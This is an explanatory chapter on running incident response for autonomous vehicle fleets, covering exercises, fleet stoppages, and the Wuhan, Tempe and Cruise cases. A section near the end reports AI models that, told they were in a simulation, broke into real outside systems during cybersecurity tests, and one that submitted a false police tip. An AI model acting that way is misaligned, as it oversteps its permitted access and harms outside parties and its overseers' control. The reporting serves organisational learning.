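The most useful measure is the time from minute 5 to the first action that would be safe whether the cause was an attack or a fault. Holding shuttle 12 is such an action, so an operator who does it at minute 8 has done well even if they cannot explain the drift. Observers should score the explanation separately. They should also count the shuttles that operators stopped for no good reason, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by stopping everything at the first alarm.

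A good score may not predict how the team would behave at work. In tests by Durieux and colleagues, some student pilots flew the simulator in ways that would have been dangerous in a real aircraft. Operators may likewise take risks with a simulated shuttle, or be more suspicious than usual because they know someone is watching. Comparing a team with its own earlier results, or with a team that has not yet had the training, is more informative than setting a pass mark.

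UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their results in phishing tests would not affect their employment. An operating company should give the same assurance before an exercise, so that operators don't hide their confusion from the observers. Anyone who does badly can practise again.

### Signs that staff are following a script

After two or three exercises, operators will know that a drifting position comes before a suspicious phone call. They may then do everything in the table on time without having thought about any of it. Observers should look for a few signs:

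- someone announces an attack before there is any evidence of one;
- an operator compares the map with the camera, ticks the box and approves the path although the two disagree;
- the team stops looking for problems as soon as it has made the call-back;
- nobody can say afterwards what evidence would have changed their mind;
- when the duty manager disappears, everyone waits because the checklist says "ask the duty manager".

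To test whether operators have only memorised the exercise, the exercise team can keep the early symptoms and change the cause. In one version, shuttle 12 has a broken receiver and no other shuttle drifts. The right response is to park that shuttle, report it and keep the service running. A team that stops all 40 shuttles has probably recognised the exercise instead of diagnosing the fault. In another version, the caller at minute 20 really is the airfield controller, who confirms the request when the operator rings back. A team that still refuses to discuss the request has learned to treat every caller as a fraud.

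In a harder version of the exercise, this time the map is correct, but an attacker is replaying old camera pictures from shuttle 12. An operator who has learned only that the camera is always right will believe them, while one who has learned to look for independent evidence may notice that the terminal clock in the pictures is twenty minutes slow, or send someone outside to look at the shuttle.

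## Responding to an attack and restarting

An operator who sees that the terminal clock in a shuttle's pictures is twenty minutes slow has good reason to suspect an attack. The order of the steps in the response matters because one step can interfere with another. For example, rebooting a computer may remove an intruder's program along with the evidence that it was there.

### Who decides at each step

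The table shows one workable arrangement for a vehicle fleet. A company can change the job titles, but it should fill in the last column before an attack. An attacker may choose a night when the manager is asleep, or call the manager's phone continuously so that nobody else can get through.

| Step | Who decides | If that person cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|
| Report the suspicion | The operator who has it | Any colleague reports it; nobody needs permission |
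| Confirm it by a separate route | Security analyst on shift | A second operator at another desk |
| Put one person in charge | Duty manager | Named deputy after two minutes, then the senior operator |
| Isolate what is compromised | Security analyst | The person in charge, from a written list of accounts and links |
| Continue, slow or stop | The person in charge, plus a second approver for the whole fleet | The deputy; without a second approver, one district at a time |
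| Protect people on the spot | The operator handling that vehicle | Any free operator, or the emergency crew at the scene |
| Keep evidence | Security analyst | Software copies the logs automatically |
| Restart | Heads of operations and security together | The vehicles stay parked |

Operators should report what they saw and leave the diagnosis for later. A report such as "The camera view doesn't match the map on shuttle 12" is useful even if the cause turns out to be a loose cable. The operator can hold the vehicle in a safe place while reporting.

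An intruder in the company's network may be reading its chat and e-mail, so to discuss their suspicions staff need mobile phones on a public network and a printed list of phone numbers. If the analyst cannot confirm or rule out an attack within about three minutes, the company should take the steps it can easily reverse and keep checking.

Putting one person in charge of the response prevents one manager from recalling the cars while another tells them to stay put. That person should not also answer requests from vehicles.

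Isolation should start with the smallest part that contains the problem, such as one account or one supplier's connection. A new password does not remove an intruder who is already logged in, so the analyst must also end any open sessions. Cutting the link to every vehicle would shut out an intruder in the control room, but it would also stop operators from seeing what the vehicles are doing. Whoever cuts the link needs to know beforehand where the vehicles will stop.

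Recorders overwrite old data, so evidence can be lost even if the attacker deletes nothing. Staff should therefore start copying data as soon as the first report comes in. If possible, they should also leave one affected vehicle untouched.

Restarting is the only step that staff postpone when nobody can approve it. A delay costs money, but restarting too early may put passengers in cars that an attacker still controls. Staff first need to close the attacker's way in, replace stolen logins and compare the vehicles' software with a trusted copy. The company can then run a few empty vehicles on quiet roads before it lets passengers back in and reopens the busier districts.

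A small first stage of a restart reliably reveals only frequent problems. If a remaining fault appears on 1% of vehicle-days, running ten vehicles for three days has a 26% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance would take about 300 vehicle-days. An intruder may also wait until the whole fleet is back before attacking again, so an uneventful first week is weak evidence of safety unless the company knows how the attacker got in.

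### Stopping a whole fleet

The mildest way to stop a fleet is to refuse new bookings and let passengers finish their trips. The company can also tell its cars to pull over at the next safe place or to stop where they are. Stopping in place is quickest, but it leaves people sitting in traffic lanes, can block ambulances and may itself cause collisions.

A simple rule helps with the choice. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, A the harm it would do if the cars carried on, and S the harm of stopping them. Stopping is worthwhile when:

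p × A > S, or p > S / A

Suppose that halting every car in its lane would do a fifth as much harm as the attack, and having the cars pull over would do a fiftieth as much. The company should then halt the cars only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%, but it should have them pull over if it thinks the chance is above 2%. In the earlier invented example, one alarm in 112 was real (0.9%), as was one in 24 (about 4%) of those an operator had confirmed. So a first alarm would not justify either kind of stop, but a confirmed alarm would justify having the cars pull over.

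The rule assumes that stopping the cars ends the attack, but cars with altered software may ignore the order, and stopping helps an attacker who wants to bring the city to a standstill. Nobody can estimate p or A well during an attack, so the calculation is more useful beforehand, for writing rules such as "pull over if three cars in one district report impossible positions".

Often only part of the fleet needs to stop. Cars near a spoofer can leave the area while the rest carry on. A malicious software update is worse, because it may have reached every car, including those that still seem to work.

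An attacker might also try to gain control of the stop command. The system would be safer if the control room could only order cars to pull over and each car chose where to stop. An intruder who sent that command would leave many cars parked in inconvenient places, which is much better than having hundreds stopped on an expressway.

### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, which had over 1,000 of them in the city. Traffic police, transport officials and company staff went out to deal with the stalled cars. Li and Woo reported for Reuters that, according to a traffic officer, at least 100 cars had stopped.

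Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis. The robotaxis' doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

Lu Guanggu, a robotaxi passenger in Wuhan, spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. His car had stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, with trucks speeding past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes his video, in which the system cut off each emergency call from the car. After about half an hour, an automated voice message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu said the car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*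 (2026) also cites a passenger who reported ringing customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of another passenger, for whom the emergency button did work. The screen showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the button, and an agent answered in under 20 seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said the passenger could get out. Baidu has not explained why some calls failed. Too many cars may have called at once for the staff to handle, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

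Customer-service staff told Wang that operations had resumed, but on 1 April they confirmed that Apollo Go had suspended service across the city. Later that month China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. The freeze prevented companies that had no part in the stoppage from adding cars or expanding to new cities. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities have since started issuing permits again.

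Apollo Go was taking bookings in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, about four months after it suspended service. FintecDaily found that it had returned mainly to simpler suburban roads, and that customers in one district could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. Starting with easier roads is sensible, but Baidu had not published the cause or its corrections by 5 September, so outsiders could not judge whether the restart was safe.

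The police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure". 凤凰网科技 calls it a failure of the cloud system, meaning the company's remote servers. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* says the cars lost contact with those servers and stopped as a precaution, but names no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a lost connection was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. The messages to passengers fit that explanation but don't prove it. None of these accounts contains evidence of an attack.

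If a lost link did stop the cars, an attacker might stop them by jamming the mobile network or flooding Baidu's servers with traffic, without breaking into any car. A response plan that begins by disconnecting the fleet could also stop the cars by accident.

A minimal risk condition need not be out of traffic, so a car stopped in the fast lane may still count as having reached one. Operators can do little for a car they cannot contact, so designers must decide in advance where it will go. In June 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft national standard that addresses this. 数智研究社 reports that the draft requires a driving system to handle the situation locally when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The system must also do all the driving itself while receiving remote assistance, according to 刘 (2026) in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批*.

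Regulators approved the standard on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (央视新闻, *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布*, 2026). TechNode notes that the final text also covers remote assistance. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, told the state news agency Xinhua that a car with no driver to fall back on should stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic (唐, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, 2026). That would rule out what happened on the Third Ring Road, at least for cars that can still move.

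Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required companies testing or demonstrating driverless vehicles to send someone to a stuck vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). This is easy for one car, but if 100 cars stopped in different parts of the city, a company might need nearly 100 people ready to leave at once.

### Aircraft and ships that cannot stop

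An airliner that receives a false satellite position has to keep flying, so the crew must replace the bad information in flight. Pilots compare the satellite position with positions from ground radio beacons and the inertial system, which calculates position from the aircraft's movements. If the satellite position looks wrong, they exclude the satellite receiver from navigation, where the aircraft allows it, and tell air traffic control, which may be able to see them on radar and give them headings.

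Excluding the receiver early matters because many aircraft use satellite data to correct the inertial system, so a false satellite position can corrupt the inertial one too. Without correction, the inertial position may drift by a mile or two an hour, which is usually accurate enough for cruising but not for landing, so the crew may have to divert to an airport with a suitable radio landing system. False positions can also set off terrain warnings. The crew should obey these unless they are certain where the aircraft is, since ignoring a real warning could be fatal.

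On an aircraft, the captain decides, and the first officer takes over if the captain cannot. A company that operates autonomous systems would benefit from a similarly clear chain of command, because staff would not have to look for the duty manager when a decision is needed.

On a ship, the officer on watch calls the master, stops the autopilot from following the satellite track, and fixes the position from radar, compass bearings and water depth. Slowing down gives the crew more time between fixes. But a loaded tanker can travel more than two nautical miles before it stops, and in a narrow strait a stationary ship may drift aground or block the ship behind it.

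Airlines can respond to GPS interference by suspending a route. In April 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month after interference made two flights turn back. Estonia's government blamed Russia. During the suspension, the airport set up an approach that did not need GPS, so Finnair could resume flights without waiting for the interference to end.

For a few hundred metres, a robotaxi on an expressway is like an aircraft in that continuing is safer than stopping. It needs a reduced driving mode that uses only its cameras, other onboard sensors and stored map to reach the next exit or shoulder. If it cannot rely on those sensors either, it may have to brake gently in its lane with its hazard lights on.

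### Cones, false bookings and fires

Members of the public have deliberately interfered with robotaxis, mostly without any technical skill. In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of cars in San Francisco belonging to Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed. Each car stayed still until someone removed the cone. Waymo called this vandalism and said it would notify the police.

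Calling the police may deter some people, but someone still has to remove the cone before the car can move. A remote assistant can see the cone but cannot remove it, so the company must send a field worker or ask somebody nearby to do it. The company should not ask a passenger to get out if the people who placed the cone are still there.

In 2025 Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer, got about 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at once. Walz said that nobody got in, and that the cars left after about ten minutes and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. The stunt would have cost about $250 in total. Waymo then stopped offering rides within two blocks of the street until the next morning. Everyone used a genuine account, so login security would not have stopped them. A limit on how many cars the company sends to one street would have helped, and would also hinder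 someone trying to lure cars into a trap.

Fires are far more dangerous. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car and threw a firework inside, starting a fire that destroyed the car. In June 2025 people set fire to at least five Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles. Waymo withdrew its cars from the area and said it did not believe anyone had specifically targeted them.

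The best response is to withdraw driverless cars early, before people can surround them. A car will not drive into people standing around it, which is the right rule but lets a few people trap the car and its passenger. Remote staff should not be able to override this rule, because an intruder in the control system could then use the same command to run someone over. Staff can talk to the passenger, keep the doors locked unless there is a fire, send the police and route other cars away. The person in charge should be able to close an area based on a news report or a call from the police, without waiting for a car to be damaged.

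### Working with police and fire services

Emergency crews often reach a stopped car before the company does. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas introduced new rules because robotaxis had blocked emergency crews. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, according to San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements* (2026). To get it, they must give the Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews.

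The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires the plan to explain how to contact a fleet specialist who is available whenever the vehicle is operating, how to remove and tow the vehicle safely, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The plan must also include any other hazard information the company considers necessary. The law does not require it to cover how the company will check that a caller is a firefighter, or what the crew should do if an attacker may be controlling the vehicle.

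A company should still cover both points, but it should not publish all the details. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists plans from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora and others, and impersonators as well as firefighters can study a published plan. The published plan should include towing instructions but omit any code word that proves a caller's identity. The company and the dispatch centre should exchange code words privately and still use the call-back check for large requests.

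The line for emergency crews must also be separate from the one for passengers. Otherwise, in a stoppage like Wuhan's, a fire captain would wait on hold behind 100 customers. The company should tell the crew how many cars have stopped, where they are and whether any might move without warning. If one might, the crew should approach it from the side and immobilise it before anyone works in front of it. The senior officer and the company's person in charge need each other's direct numbers, because one controls the scene and the other controls the fleet.

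The state is unlikely to decide for the company that its vehicles should stop. According to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the Texas motor-vehicle department can act only against a vehicle that could cause serious bodily injury. Even then, the law requires the department to give the company notice and reasonable time to correct the problem before suspending the authorisation. That process is fair to a company disputing a fault, but much too slow for an attack in progress.

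In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation also urged developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. KLVI's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reported that the department wanted changes by the end of that month.

Emergency crews need practice as well as a written plan. In September 2026, emergency workers in Austin trained on Tesla's Cybercab before a spell of severe weather (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*). Tesla designed the car without a steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter cannot get in and drive it away. A joint exercise could add a false evacuation order or a car that moves unexpectedly, and would show whether the phone numbers in the plan still work.

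### Decisions for the airport shuttles

The airport could print the table below and keep a copy at each of the four operators' desks. If the duty manager does not answer within two minutes, the deputy decides. If neither answers, the senior operator decides. Nobody needs permission to hold a single shuttle.

| What the operator sees | First action | Who decides | When to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
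| One shuttle's map and camera disagree | Hold it clear of the service road | Its operator | A mechanic has checked it, and its position matches a landmark |
| Several shuttles drift the same way | Start no new trips; send moving shuttles to the nearest lay-by | Duty manager | The cause is known; five empty shuttles run first |
| An account sends commands its owner did not give | Suspend it, end its sessions and hold the shuttles it commanded | Security analyst, or the duty manager if the analyst is away | Staff have checked those shuttles; the owner gets a new login in person |
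| All shuttles lose contact | Shuttles clear the service road and park by themselves; staff go out to them | Built into the software; duty manager sends the staff | The link has been steady for an hour; ten shuttles run first |
| A caller orders every shuttle to stop | Start no new trips; call back on the listed number | Duty manager | The airfield controller confirms that the route is open |
| People surround a shuttle | Talk to the passengers, call airport police and divert other shuttles | Its operator | Police say the area is safe, and staff have inspected the shuttle |

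## Investigating failures and correcting the organisation

The airport restarts its shuttles once staff know what made them drift. Knowing that someone was spoofing GPS near Terminal 2 may be enough to restart them, but it doesn't explain why operators took twelve minutes to notice, or why the deputy thought only the duty manager could stop the fleet. The reasons usually lie in rosters, budgets and permissions that managers approved months earlier. Investigators tend to start with whoever touched the system last, and they have to keep asking why until they reach the managers' decisions.

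### The Uber crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018. Nobody had attacked the car. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

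The investigators then asked why so much depended on the driver. If they had not, the remedy would have been to dismiss her.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it ignored where she had been, so it never predicted her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers for this. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, then held off braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to let the driver take over. Even then it would not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only when that could prevent a crash altogether. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference.

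That left the driver as the last safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried a second person, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave that task to the driver and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. The NTSB pointed out that the second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of their own duties.

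Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules made phone use at the wheel a reason for dismissal. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so it could not say how many checks it had made or judge how common violations were.

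The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of the Tempe driver, who had completed the route 73 times and received a performance award. Ten random still images from her last trip would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of her looking down. Reviewing recordings of earlier trips would have revealed this behaviour only if she had behaved the same way then.

Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager. The division had a drug-testing policy but did not test the Tempe driver before the crash or after it, although her supervisor came to the scene.

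Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Uber had made the following changes by the time the NTSB reported.

| Decision behind the crash | Correction |
|---|---|
| One person per car | Two people again; the driver only watches the road |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings | A camera system alerts the car's operator when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor |
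| The software held off emergency braking | It brakes at once, even if it can only reduce the impact |
| Engineers switched off the Volvo's own braking | The Volvo system stays on |
| The head of operations also managed safety | An independent safety department, under people with long experience |
| The phone policy was part of a larger booklet | A separate policy that each driver signs |

The NTSB wrote that these changes "begin to address" the deficiencies. Uber expected to have a full safety management system by 2024, but it sold the division to Aurora in a deal that closed in January 2021.

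An attacker could have exploited most of the original weaknesses. A bribed driver could have ignored the road for weeks without a supervisor noticing. Anyone who distracted an honest driver would have disabled the last safeguard.

It is easy to judge Uber's managers too harshly in retrospect. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns of hindsight bias, which leads investigators to exaggerate what people could have foreseen, and of outcome bias, which leads them to judge a decision by its result. Removing the second person may have looked reasonable in 2017, when the tablet did simplify the work. But by February 2018 Uber had caught 18 drivers using their phones, and it still sent them out alone. Outcome bias may also affect discipline. Nine of those drivers were retrained, while the Tempe driver, who did much the same thing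 on a night when someone died, was convicted of a crime.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the robotaxi had mistaken the frontal impact for a side collision. The crash was not an attack. Cruise lost its permit largely because of what it failed to tell officials afterwards.

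Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had happened. The firm's lawyers collected over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They established that an engineer had told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning about the dragging, and that more than 100 employees knew about it before the first meeting with officials. Cruise (2024) filed their report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Cruise had planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but the internet connection kept failing, and nobody described the part that officials could not see.

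| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 10:05 a.m. | A video that connection problems interrupted; no mention of the dragging | – |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The same, with the video paused at the impact | Full video at 1:40 p.m.; first written account on 2 November, in a recall report |
| California DMV, 11:30 a.m. | The same, though nobody could establish which video it saw | Heard of the movement from another agency; full video after ten days |
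| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times; they asked about the dragging | – |
| CPUC, by phone | No mention of the dragging; Cruise says it offered the video, and the commission's analyst denies it | Full video on 19 October, with a written answer that left out the dragging |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the robotaxi hit her | Cruise did not correct its account |

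Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about it drafted the first, and the lawyer and communications director who had to approve the report did not add it. Before the second, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that nothing had changed and told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise did not require a lawyer to review that decision. In the third report, Cruise disclosed that the car had pulled her forward, after General Motors urged it to do so.

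People much closer to the crash had seen signs of the dragging that night. A contractor photographed a trail of blood on the road. According to notes that a colleague took over a week later, one of Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona had seen and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two assistants only after Cruise had laid off a quarter of its workforce in December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. A company should therefore interview everyone who was on duty before it dismisses anyone.

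The review blamed poor leadership at Cruise, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. "There was no captain of the ship", the lawyers wrote. Senior managers missed important meetings, and each team prepared separately for its own regulator. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee said staff had abandoned it because it took too much manual work.

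The lawyers also found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Cruise was right to correct them. But hours after learning that its car had not stopped immediately after the impact, Cruise was still telling reporters that the car had. A company that has been attacked may be just as tempted to describe the attacker accurately and leave out its own part in what happened, because it has an outsider to blame.

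Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, partly because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the same day. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in San Francisco that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission is difficult to reconcile with the review's conclusion.

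The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive and other senior executives resigned, and the company accepted the law firm's conclusions, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise offered the state $75,000 when it faced a possible $1.5 million fine. Cruise eventually paid the CPUC $112,500. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

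Replacing the executives might not have been enough. Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the review, thought much of the conduct it condemned is normal in technology companies, though not in industries where mistakes kill people. Cruise had usually shown regulators a video and waited for questions, and presumably nobody had objected before.

### Software agents outside their test environment

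Similar questions arise when the autonomous system is a program. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and it was connected to the internet. Claude was the intruder in these incidents, even though no outsider had attacked Anthropic.

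Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. That finding, like the finding about the phone in Tempe, concerns the last actor in the chain. The organisational fault was that the tests' safety depended on a boundary nobody had adequately checked. A company running such tests should have someone who did not set up the environment confirm that it is closed. It should also have someone watching who can end the test.

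In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a sensible first correction because it doesn't depend on a model recognising where it is, though it prevents tests that need the live internet.

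One of these actions was a false tip that a Claude model submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police were angrier that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay they called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October 2026.

A company can fail to notice an action, or notice it and fail to tell the people affected. Cruise knew about the dragging within hours, so its delay was entirely in telling them. To notice actions in time, staff need to review what agents send to outside systems within a day or so, while the recipients can still limit the damage. The company should also name someone who must phone the affected organisation without waiting for the full investigation.

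### How shortcuts become normal

Most people in these cases probably did not feel they were breaking a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, which killed all seven crew members. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the rocket boosters after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

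Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, described a different kind of gradual change in *Friendly Fire* (2000), which he called practical drift. In 1994, with no enemy involved, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Each group had adapted the written procedures to suit its own daily work, and helicopter crews routinely used the wrong identification code in the area. The adaptations caused no trouble while the groups worked separately, but when they had to work together, each assumed that the others were following the written rules.

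Commercial pressure can have the same effect. Appicharla cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that economic pressure and heavy workloads move organisations towards unsafe states. Uber's removal of the second operator fits this account well, since the company saved money immediately and saw no harm for about five months.

Drift also helps attackers hide. If every operator at the airport shares logins, someone using a stolen account looks like a colleague helping out. An impersonator doesn't need an excuse to avoid a callback if nobody makes one.

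Managers rarely notice these changes by asking people whether they follow the rules, but they can often find them in records. The table gives examples of signs to look for in a vehicle fleet.

| Record | Possible sign of drift |
|---|---|
| Time between the first and second approval of a fleet-wide command | The second person regularly approves within a few seconds |
| Refusals by the second person | None all year, even in exercises |
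| Incoming requests matched with outgoing calls | Fewer call-backs each month |
| Time operators look at a picture before approving | It falls from eight seconds to three, though the pictures are no easier |
| Temporary permissions | Managers keep renewing them |
| Logins matched with the roster | An account is active at two desks, or while its owner is off duty |
| Completed checks, including those that found nothing | Supervisors make fewer in busy months |

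A small random sample can be enough to show roughly how often operators omit a check. Suppose a supervisor examines 20 telephone requests a week. Over four weeks, the supervisor will find on average one or two omissions if operators omit the call-back 2% of the time, and about eight if they omit it 10% of the time. The supervisor also has to record the calls that operators handled correctly, which Uber failed to do with its video checks.

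When investigators do find a shortcut in the records, the rule may be the problem. Operators may have stopped calling back because the listed number always goes to voicemail. In that case the airport should fix the number before it disciplines anyone.

### Decertification and protection from retaliation

If an operator tells a plausible caller too much or holds a door for a stranger, records won't show it. The company will probably find out only if someone admits the mistake, and people are less likely to do that if they expect punishment. A just culture is a policy of treating honest mistakes differently from recklessness, so that people report them.

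Waymo's policy of instantly decertifying assistants who make mistakes has a good safety argument behind it. An assistant who has misunderstood how a school bus signals could receive another request about one within minutes. Instant decertification also limits the damage if the apparent mistake came from an intruder using the assistant's account.

Waymo logs every interaction, so it can find many wrong answers even if the remote assistants who gave them don't report them. But an assistant who is taken off live work after every mistake has a reason not to report a mistake that the logs don't show. That reason is stronger if decertified assistants also lose pay, and Waymo's letter to Senator Markey doesn't specify whether they do.

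Aurora's promise not to retaliate covers reports of safety concerns as well as fatigue. Interiano describes a reporting programme in which the safety department tracks each concern until someone resolves it. That follow-up matters because people stop reporting when nothing happens. The promise could also encourage early warnings about a confusing prompt or a colleague who shares passwords. But Aurora's letter leaves unclear whether the promise protects people who report their own mistakes, and employees will judge the promise by how Aurora treats the first person who relies on it.

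Uber's experience shows why encouraging reports may not be enough. The company asked drivers to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but the official penalty for using a phone at the wheel was dismissal, and no colleague reported the Tempe driver.

The best evidence for just culture comes from aviation. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without penalty, except in cases such as gross negligence. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, records 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. NASA's reporting system for American aviation, which removes names from reports, has received over two million since it began in 1976.

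More reports do not prove that there were fewer accidents, and they make a company look worse at first. Amy Edmondson found in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) that better-led hospital nursing teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to report them. A manager whose bonus depends on few reports therefore has a reason to discourage them. None of this research tested whether protected reporting helps stop deliberate attacks, though it seems likely to help with honest mistakes that attackers exploit, such as clicking a malicious link.

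Investigators can ask whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation, a useful test that James Reason adopted from the psychologist Neil Johnston. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent a repeat. Many assistants might misread a blurred picture, so the company should improve the picture. The Tempe driver is a harder case because most people would agree that nobody should stream a show while supervising a test car. But Uber had found 18 other drivers breaking the phone policy, so both the driver and the supervision needed correcting.

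The policies at Waymo and Aurora are compatible. A company could take an assistant off live work immediately, keep paying them during retraining, and promise not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly. It should still punish bribery, recklessness and concealment. Otherwise a corrupt operator could open a door for an accomplice and then report it as an honest mistake.

### Sharing details or keeping them secret

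Reports are more useful when other companies can read them, but attackers may read them too. Nuro, which develops self-driving software, told Senator Markey that publishing the details he wanted could create security vulnerabilities. Waymo withheld its operating procedures and staffing ratios because disclosure would help competitors and create a national security risk.

Some of this caution is justified. An attacker would like to know how many waiting requests make a company withdraw its cars. But Waymo gave commercial and security reasons together, so outsiders can't tell which details would help an attacker and which would only help a rival. Both Waymo and Zoox let NHTSA publish their crash descriptions in full, so at least some companies think they can describe what went wrong without revealing too much.

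Secrecy also leaves other companies exposed to the same fault. In August and September 2026, Meta and Google confirmed that their own AI models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported. If the first company to notice the problem had privately warned the others early, they might have checked their test environments, though the warning might have come too late for some of these incidents.

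Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent, since anything they write down may later appear in a lawsuit. Every page of the Quinn Emanuel report is headed "Privileged and Confidential", and Cruise released it after a judge ordered the company to file it. American law reduces this problem for NTSB investigations by barring the use of the board's reports in civil suits for damages, but companies' own reports have no such general protection.

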